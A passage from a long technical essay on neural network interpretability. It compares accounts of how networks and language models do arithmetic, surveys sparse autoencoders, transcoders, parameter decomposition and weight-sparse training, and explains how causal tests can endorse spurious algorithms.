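where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. This was true in networks of both kinds, and also in simpler networks without attention. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute these responses very differently. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, which programmers can write using different data structures without changing the basic strategy.

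Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the networks do the same thing in detail. Their argument starts from the formula above. If φ and φ′ are equal, then the input to the unit is

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

This depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's average. A unit of this kind receives the same input for 1 + 7 as for 2 + 8.

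Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to the hidden units belonging to one of its circles, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's averages do. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, hidden units in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which earlier researchers had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

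This is good evidence that the first hidden layers of the two kinds of network are much more alike than the earlier account implied. But it doesn't explain why the Clock network had no trouble with nearly opposite pairs when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle. It should have had trouble if its hidden units received only the average. The remaining 1% of the variance may matter. In Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, features with a very small share of the variance were still essential to the output. Researchers could check by removing everything outside the disc and then testing nearly opposite pairs with only one circle, so that the other circles couldn't compensate.

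If the two kinds of network do differ in how they form the sum, whether they run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. A coarse description that includes only the two inputs on circles, the coordinates of their sum, and a score for each candidate answer fits both procedures. A finer description of the Pizza also includes the average point, which the Clock lacks. Geiger and colleagues point out that descriptions of computations commonly differ in this way. For example, Adam is a particular version of stochastic gradient descent, a general method of training networks, and a program that runs Adam needs further details, such as how large a step to take. Two programs can therefore both run stochastic gradient descent without both running Adam.

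McCracken and colleagues can be right that the procedures share a template even if Zhong and colleagues are right that they differ. The template predicts how many circles a network needs as the modulus grows, but only a more detailed description of the procedure predicts which sums the network will get wrong when one circle is left.

McCracken and colleagues place their template at Marr's top level (what a system computes and why). This seems too high, because a lookup table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would satisfy a description at that level, and the template rules out such a table. The template is therefore a coarse description of an algorithm.

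### Circles and partial rules in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studied represent a number using several circles and a straight line, which together form a kind of helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so numbers that differ by a circle's period are at the same point on it. For example, 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 and the line give the number's approximate size.

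To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a version of the interchange intervention to sums with the wrong first number. Inserting the actual activity for the right number raised the right answer's score in GPT-J by up to 8.34. Inserting only the helix's approximation of that activity raised the score by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the success did not come merely from fitting a flexible shape.

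Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum at the last position of the input, where the model produces the answer. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build this helix, and later layers turn it into an answer. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. The researchers established that the models have circles for the two inputs and for the sum, but they say they could not isolate how the models get from the inputs to the sum. The Pizza algorithm also starts and ends with such circles, and the researchers mention it as a reason to expect that language models may combine several methods.

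In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two Llama models. They first identified a circuit, the subset of components that does most of the arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values, the right answer kept 96% of its normal score on their measure. About 200 hidden units in each of the later layers were enough.

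Many of these units respond to a recognisable set of problems. For instance, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the right answer, 158, and 30 others. If another unit raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and a few more such units would give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor memorisation.

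They matched 91% of the most important units to such rules, but the matching was fairly loose. It required an overlap of only 0.6 between the problems that most activated a unit and the problems the rule covers. They also deleted the units for each type of rule and checked whether the model did worse on the problems that rule covers. This is a sensible test of whether the units matter, but it can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because deleting a unit that helps to build one part of a circle should also do the most damage to the sums that fall in that part.

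*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95, and the model never has to carry a 1 as the column machine does.

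This account is compatible with the helix, whose period-10 circle gives the last digit and whose line and largest circle give the rough size. It also resembles the partial rules, since some of those concern ranges of results. But the research covers different models, so the resemblance doesn't show that the models all use one method. Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the individual rules fit together into a general procedure, a question that also arose about the Othello network.

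### When the obvious circle is the wrong one

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) helps connect these accounts by studying how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months on a circle. Small networks do modular addition on circles, so a natural guess is that the model moves six places round the circle of months.

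It does something else. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. To show this, the researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the sum, and then swapped it between different kinds of question. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. When they copied in the other direction, from a question about months into an ordinary sum, it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. (This counts cases in which it gave a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114, which happened surprisingly often.)

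The second experiment also distinguishes the two hypotheses. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers when the researchers copied them into an addition problem. The model had therefore not yet reduced them to months, because both sums correspond to March and would be at the same point on a circle of 12 months.

Probes could still decode the circle of months in every layer at the position of the month's name. In layer 18, at the last position, the model combines the month with the number of months to add, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Someone who had decoded the circle at the month's name and assumed that the model uses it to add would have been wrong about the algorithm.

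An alignment search can find spurious features, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports for two-digit addition. But Feucht and colleagues also have evidence from individual hidden units. They identified 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the part of the activity containing the sum. Deleting those units reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other hidden units in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

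The 28 units form groups, each with its own period, and the outputs of each group add up to a point on a circle. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22, and the group with period 2 points to "even". The period-2 group has only two units, one of which responds when both numbers are even. Deleting both units made the model more likely to choose neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

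This suggests how two of the accounts could both be partly right. A single unit that responds to two even numbers seems to follow one of Nikankin and colleagues' partial rules, but a group of units together forms the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Each group covers the possible sums at regular intervals, and the model uses the same groups for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is evidence that the rules are organised, at least in this layer of this model.

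The study also partly explains how the model combines two numbers. Each hidden unit in Llama calculates two weighted sums, adjusts one, and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28 units, one sum responds to the month, day or hour and the other to the amount being added. The Clock's identities require multiplication. However, in plain addition all 28 units mix both numbers in both sums, and Feucht and colleagues do not show that the units' outputs follow the identities term by term. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, so the circles may not be the only information that later layers use.

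A general procedure for addition should work on new problems. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites this shared circuit as a reason to trust the model on additions it hasn't seen, provided that the circuit continues to control the output. That condition matters because Llama can add 20 and 10 correctly and still fail to turn 30 into June when asked what month is twenty months after October. It often gets such questions wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues copied the activity from questions it had got wrong into an addition problem, the correct sum appeared 63% of the time. The researchers have not yet worked out how Llama converts the sum into a month.

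## Describing the transformations from a network's weights

In one sense, researchers already know how Llama converts a sum into a month, because its weights specify every step. A typical layer of hidden units changes the activity h into

h + W₂ max(0, W₁h),

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Llama's own rule is only a little more complicated. Anyone with the weights can calculate each state from the one before it, which nobody can do from the wiring diagram of a brain. But Llama has eight billion weights, and no one can follow eight billion numbers as a step-by-step procedure. In the modular addition networks, researchers could compress a large matrix into ten simple patterns. Nobody has found a comparably short description of a whole language model.

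Single weights explain very little. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short program to describe those places, and tested the description on new text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, they found reliable descriptions for only 0.4% of the weights they sampled. Researchers therefore look for larger units of explanation, mostly in the network's activity.

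### Structure in the data or in the network

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that this is likely to uncover "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model", meaning the features that the network's own computations use. A layer with three hidden units shows how the two can differ. The input x is a whole number from 0 to 3, and the units compute

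h₀ = max(0, x), h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2).

| x | h₀, h₁, h₂ | h₀ + 2h₁ + 2h₂ | h₀ − 2h₁ + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 1 |

The network squares x with the first set of output weights and outputs whether x is odd with the second. The hidden activity is identical in both cases, so no analysis of that activity could show which function the network computes.

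The most popular tool for analysing activity is the sparse autoencoder, which Tiwari and colleagues used on Gemma. In its simplest form, it turns a layer's activity h into a large set of features, f = max(0, Eh + b), and rebuilds the activity as Df. Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise

‖h − Df‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the second term penalises having many active features. Nothing in this expression depends on what the next layer does with h.

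Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Two features, such as "red" and "square", would then be active for each object. An autoencoder can instead learn the four features "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", so that only one is active for each object. The penalty on active features favours these four even though the network doesn't use them. Activity can also contain patterns that the network ignores. If all the inputs (x, y) happen to lie on a complicated curve, the curve will show up in the activity even if the network treats x and y as unrelated.

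*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A separate language model described what each feature responded to, then used its description to judge which words in new examples had activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

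A random network has learned nothing about language, but it responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a "cat" feature in it that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Their result shows that a feature can have a clear description without being part of a learned computation, though they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks.

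Readers raised two main objections to Chughtai and Bushnaq's article. The first was that researchers can test a feature by altering it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this gives some evidence that the feature matters, but that a direction close to the one the network uses would pass the same test. The second was that "red square" and "red circle" are still useful, because adding their effects gives the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same is true of the raw hidden units, which also contain all the information, and that the whole task is to find the right way to combine it.

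Which side is right depends on the purpose. Either set of features can be used to check whether a model has detected a red object. The difference matters for identifying an algorithm, because a procedure with separate variables for colour and shape has different intermediate quantities from one that handles each combination separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that they don't have a conclusive argument, and point out that their title includes the word "may". They suggest including information about how the network uses its activity, either from several layers at once or from the weights.

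### Replacing a layer with a readable substitute

A *transcoder* is an autoencoder trained to predict what the layer adds to h, instead of h itself. In the formula above, this addition is W₂ max(0, W₁h). The transcoder's features must therefore help to reproduce a transformation. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

Researchers then put transcoders in place of the hidden units, run a prompt, and draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features. The strength of the link from feature a to feature c is usually

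a × ∂c/∂a,

which is the activity of a multiplied by how sensitive c is to a small change in it. Researchers delete the weak links and try to interpret the rest. This is how they found the two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit the method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in models that companies actually deploy. They add that it doesn't fully explain where a model directs its attention, and that it gives clean results only for one prompt at a time.

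A link in such a graph also doesn't specify a rule. Suppose a = b = 1, and compare c = a + b with c = ab + 1. Under both rules, c = 2 and the links from a and b have a strength of 1. But if a = b = 3, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 10. The graph for the original input doesn't show whether the network adds or multiplies, which is the kind of difference that separates the Pizza from the Clock.

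The substitute may also take different steps from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network with known workings, in which transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps. For example, a network might first compute "p and q" and then combine the result with r. A cross-layer transcoder could detect all three inputs at once and send the answer directly to the output. The answer would be correct, but the transcoder would have skipped the intermediate step of computing "p and q".

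One way to avoid these problems is to analyze the model's own hidden units instead of a substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that these units describe the model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly through them.

### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

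W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Given the activity h, part c takes its dot product with one direction, v_c, and adds that multiple of another direction, u_c, to the output, giving a contribution of (v_c · h)u_c. The model's 24 matrices had about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, so the researchers looked for one in which the model needs as few parts as possible on each input. They also required that removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, leave the output almost unchanged. Removing all the others at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score, so the model is using both. The researchers therefore used an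 adversarial search during training to look for the removals that would change the output most.

The adversary greatly changes the explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found a set of 6 parts that could produce this answer when they didn't use the adversary, and a set of 150 when they did.

| Parts kept | Probability of "her" with the other parts off | Probability with the other parts set by the adversary |
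|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two paths. One carries information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other detects the verb and raises the scores of pronouns. The six parts give a higher probability than the full model does, but they are not the whole algorithm, because they don't suppress the computations that would lead to other words. The larger set is more complete, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand all of it. They did find signs that "his" is the default. When they ran the princess sentence using only the six parts that suffice for "The prince lost", the model predicted "his".

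They also used the decomposition to edit the model, rewriting the output of a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects.

Unlike a transcoder, the decomposition stays within the original architecture, and it seems to depend less on the researchers' choices. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed transcoders more features, the number in use grew almost in proportion, whereas the number of weight parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even with eight times the capacity. But the decomposition is far from exact. With only the parts it marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer adversarial search can also still ruin the output by altering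 parts marked as unimportant. The researchers don't know how much resistance to require, because a strong adversary can exploit faint noise in parts that are nearly idle. They also trace influence between parts with attribution graphs, which don't give the rules that connect the parts.

The method also gives uninterpretable parts in models with more than four layers, according to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a more scalable version. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the network uses for chosen inputs. They extracted the parts of a four-layer model that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects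 on other text.

### Training networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues changed how the network was trained instead of how it was analyzed. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

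One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first layer of hidden units produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head (one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, so the researchers could state every intermediate quantity and every rule.

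Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 symbols would give an average of 0.2, and the network would correctly close both. The same two brackets among 40 symbols would give 0.05, and the network would mistakenly close only one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete network makes this mistake on long lists, as do ordinary networks of similar ability. They could also make it close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

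Drori (2026) reproduced the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* but presented evidence that the small circuits don't reflect what the networks really compute. The princess example shows how this could happen, since a few parts can give the right answer when everything else is off and still leave out much of the computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test. Their bracket prediction is stronger evidence because it concerned mistakes by the complete network that a correct bracket counter would not make.

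Sparse training also makes more individual weights understandable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' networks. In a separate pair of networks with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse network and 1.5% for the ordinary one. These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but don't fully explain what it does.

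The main drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. This suggests that the two networks share an intermediate quantity, but not that they compute it in the same way.

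### How a language model decides to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) started with a representation in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found the transformations that use it. Many documents have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts their text must also predict the line breaks. It receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no indication of how many characters each contains. In one prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

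The researchers first fitted probes and swapped activity, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then used an attribution graph to find features for the current character count, the width of the previous line, and the number of characters remaining. One feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

Ten such features covered all the counts up to 150, and they were pieces of a single curve. The average activity for each count fell along this twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in these averages. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985. Replacing the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model inserted a line break, so the model uses the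 curve.

The curve makes it possible to compare two numbers. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which is the dot product of a vector from the current position and a vector from the earlier one. If the model stored the count i and the width k along straight lines, the score would be proportional to i × k, which just keeps rising as the line gets longer. Suppose instead that both numbers are angles on a circle, at 5° per character, and that the head's weights turn the count forward by 25°. The score is then

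cos(5°(k − i − 5)),

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. A count of 45 moves from 225° to 250°, the position of a width of 50. The same weights match a count of 60 with a width of 65, so the head needs no separate rule for each width. (A circle would confuse counts that are 72 apart, a problem that the model's more complicated curve reduces.)

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights. They fitted probes for every count and every width, then passed the probes' directions through the head's weight matrices. Before this step, the count and width directions had a similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count's direction lined up almost perfectly with that of a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

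The model needs several of these heads, each with a different offset, because a single head can respond in the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next word, n, in almost perpendicular directions. A weighted sum can therefore calculate r − n, and the line should break if the result is negative, as in the example, where 8 − 10 = −2. On real text, a simple boundary of this kind ranked a position that needed a break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

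The researchers also worked out much of how the model counts characters. Five heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

The researchers used this account to design a test on new inputs. Some of the counting heads find the start of a line by attending to the previous line break, but they also respond to "@@", which marks a starting point in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

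The study partly answers Chughtai and Bushnaq. Features from the activity were a productive starting point, but they divided one curve into ten pieces, and the researchers needed the heads' weights to show what the model does with the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call the drawback of stopping at the pieces a "complexity tax". They could describe the curve so precisely because they could vary the character count at will and label every example, which would be much harder for a vaguer quantity. They still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words of more than one token, and their account of how it chooses the next word relies on the attribution graph alone.

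## How a network can pass a causal test without running the algorithm

Most of the accounts above rely at some point on a causal test. Passing such a test is evidence for an algorithm only if rival algorithms would have failed it, and even in very small networks several rivals often pass.

### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal case. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is

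Y = A or B,

which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. Suppose a researcher looks for the responsible circuit by setting everything outside a candidate circuit to 0. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, as does B alone, and as do both together. A preference for the smallest circuit doesn't help. It rejects the pair, which is the correct answer, and it can't choose between A and B because they are interchangeable.

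Intervening on single units in the complete network shows that neither A nor B is the only path from X to the output. If X is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the output stays at 1, whereas it would change to 0 if A were the only path. Setting B to 0 rules out B in the same way. An interchange intervention can also rule out A, since copying A's value from a run on input 0 into a run on input 1 leaves the output at 1.

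This is easy because the example has only two units and we know about both. In a real network, researchers usually intervene on features they have already found, perhaps with a decoder, so they can miss others that matter just as much. They can even miss features that they test by deletion. In the example, deleting either A or B alone doesn't change Y, so someone who checked the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Language models can compensate for a deleted component in a similar way, which researchers call the "hydra effect".

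An algorithm can also pass a swap test while leaving out a variable that the network computes. In the hierarchical equality experiment, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was whether the first pair matches scored 99%. Someone who had tested only that algorithm would have had little reason to suspect that the network also computes whether the second pair matches.

### Counting the rivals

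In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and find out how many pass a causal test. The network computed XOR and had two hidden layers of three units each.

They first ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from the gates before it. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent readings.

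They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from logic gates and trying to match the gates to every possible group of units. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so the test didn't show which algorithm the network runs or where.

So many circuits passed partly because the test was lenient. Each circuit only had to work without the rest of the network, and the sentence about the princess showed how much such a circuit can leave out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed swap tests. But apart from some random noise, the network had only four distinct inputs, so each algorithm made few predictions that could have failed.

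When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, perhaps because it then had less spare capacity. Networks that perform many tasks may therefore have fewer matches. However, the researchers still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and nobody can carry out such a count for a whole language model.

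Some of these explanations would be compatible if they differed only in how much detail they gave, just as the Clock and the Pizza are compatible when described coarsely enough. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by comparing explanations at the same level of detail. They leave open whether the remaining conflicts matter. Physicists get identical predictions from the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, although the two posit different underlying entities. Conflicts between explanations of a network may likewise not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control it, but they do matter to someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs, because the rival algorithms have different intermediate steps.

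*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers report every explanation that survives their tests, not just the one their method happened to return. It adds that dropping an intervention from the tests cannot shrink this set of explanations and may enlarge it.

### When any algorithm fits any network

How many algorithms pass also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues concerns maps that can be as complicated as one likes, provided that they are reversible. It makes five assumptions:

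- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activity that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Given these, there is always a map under which every interchange intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts, whichever algorithm one picks.

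The table machine for adding numbers can pass a causal test for carrying even though it never carries. Suppose its table has a vast number of spare entries that no sum ever reaches, and every possible answer appears among them many times. During 42 + 36 the carry should be 0, and setting it to 1 should change the answer to 88. To make the machine pass, we pick a spare entry that contains 88 and define being at that entry as adding 42 and 36 with a carry of 1. "Setting the carry to 1" then means sending the machine to that entry, where it returns 88. If we choose a different spare entry for each problem, the machine passes every test, because we did the carrying ourselves when we chose the entries.

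A network needs no extra entries, because its activity can take far more values than its inputs ever produce. The second assumption ensures that the map can identify which input the network received, and the third ensures that a suitable activity exists for every answer. The fifth covers swaps that change nothing, where the network's own answer must already be right. The same kind of trick allowed Chalmers's simple machine to count as testing for primes.

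The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce any output.

Even if a map exists, it may be too hard to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps and repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With linear maps, the scores for the algorithms that compare pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With the more complicated maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. A low score with a linear map is therefore weak evidence that a layer no longer keeps two variables apart. On an untrained network, the most complicated map reached over 80% accuracy, where chance is about 50%.

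They also used a task called *indirect object identification*, in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Here the giver is named second, so the algorithm answers with the first name.

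The researchers tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. The complicated maps still scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complicated map scored almost perfectly before and after that point. A model with random weights can't be running an algorithm for a task it can't do, so in these cases the algorithm must have come from the map. These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption.

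Running an analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism is a good general check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for running many statistical tests.

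The same check can weaken the evidence from probing. Linear probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than those in the random copies.

### The reply from prediction

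One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiments on indirect objects, the scores of linear maps tracked the model's performance fairly closely during training, as a good test's should. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Also, if a network stores a variable in a complicated way, a test limited to simple maps will miss it.

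Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. On this view, a good explanation must also predict what a system does on inputs that weren't used to construct the explanation. Our map for the table machine can't do this, because it has to specify a spare entry separately for each problem. For a problem that isn't on our list, the map gives no prediction until someone works out the answer.

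One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. They trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with an entirely different set. Accuracy was low, so the map had not captured a general variable for the order of the names. They accept that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

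Whether a map passes depends partly on how new the test inputs are. The maps that scored 100% on untrained models also scored 100% on held-out sentences, as long as the sentences used familiar names. A map that has memorised one aspect of the inputs will pass any test that keeps that aspect fixed, so researchers have to decide which changes an explanation should withstand.

### Parasite features

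Even a rotation can give a misleading result. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes a hypothetical language model with normal English grammar. One direction in its activity represents whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and a separate direction determines whether the next verb will be singular or plural. The subject's gender has no effect on the verb, since the model writes both "the man is" and "the woman is".

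We can write the activity as two numbers, (gender, verb number). The first is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the model uses a plural verb when the second is positive. The base is a sentence about a man, with activity (−3, −1), and the source is a sentence about a woman, with activity (3, −1). The model uses "is" in both because the second number is negative.

Now suppose that an alignment search picks the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase together, and swaps the component along it. The source minus the base is (6, 0). The component of this difference along the diagonal is (3, 3), so the new activity is

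(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).

The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". Copying from a sentence about a woman changed the verb because the diagonal overlaps with two unrelated directions. One differs between the sentences, and the other affects the output. The swap therefore makes gender appear to control the verb when it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination of directions a *parasite feature*.

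A rotation can do this only if the first direction separates the inputs widely enough. If the values for gender were −0.3 and 0.3, the same swap would raise the verb number only from −1 to −0.7, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can also stretch the activity. For example, it could add five units of verb number for every unit of difference in gender, which would turn (−0.3, −1) into (0.3, 2).

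Sutter and colleagues prove that some linear map will always link two directions in this way if one separates the inputs into two groups and the other controls the output. The groups must also be far apart compared with the spread within each, or a swap within one group could change the output by accident. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour shows that the explanation is wrong. If gender controlled the verb, the model would write "the woman are" without any intervention, which it does not. Requiring an explanation to predict behaviour therefore rules this one out, but this requirement helps less when the spurious algorithm gives the right answers.

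### A carry that may not be one

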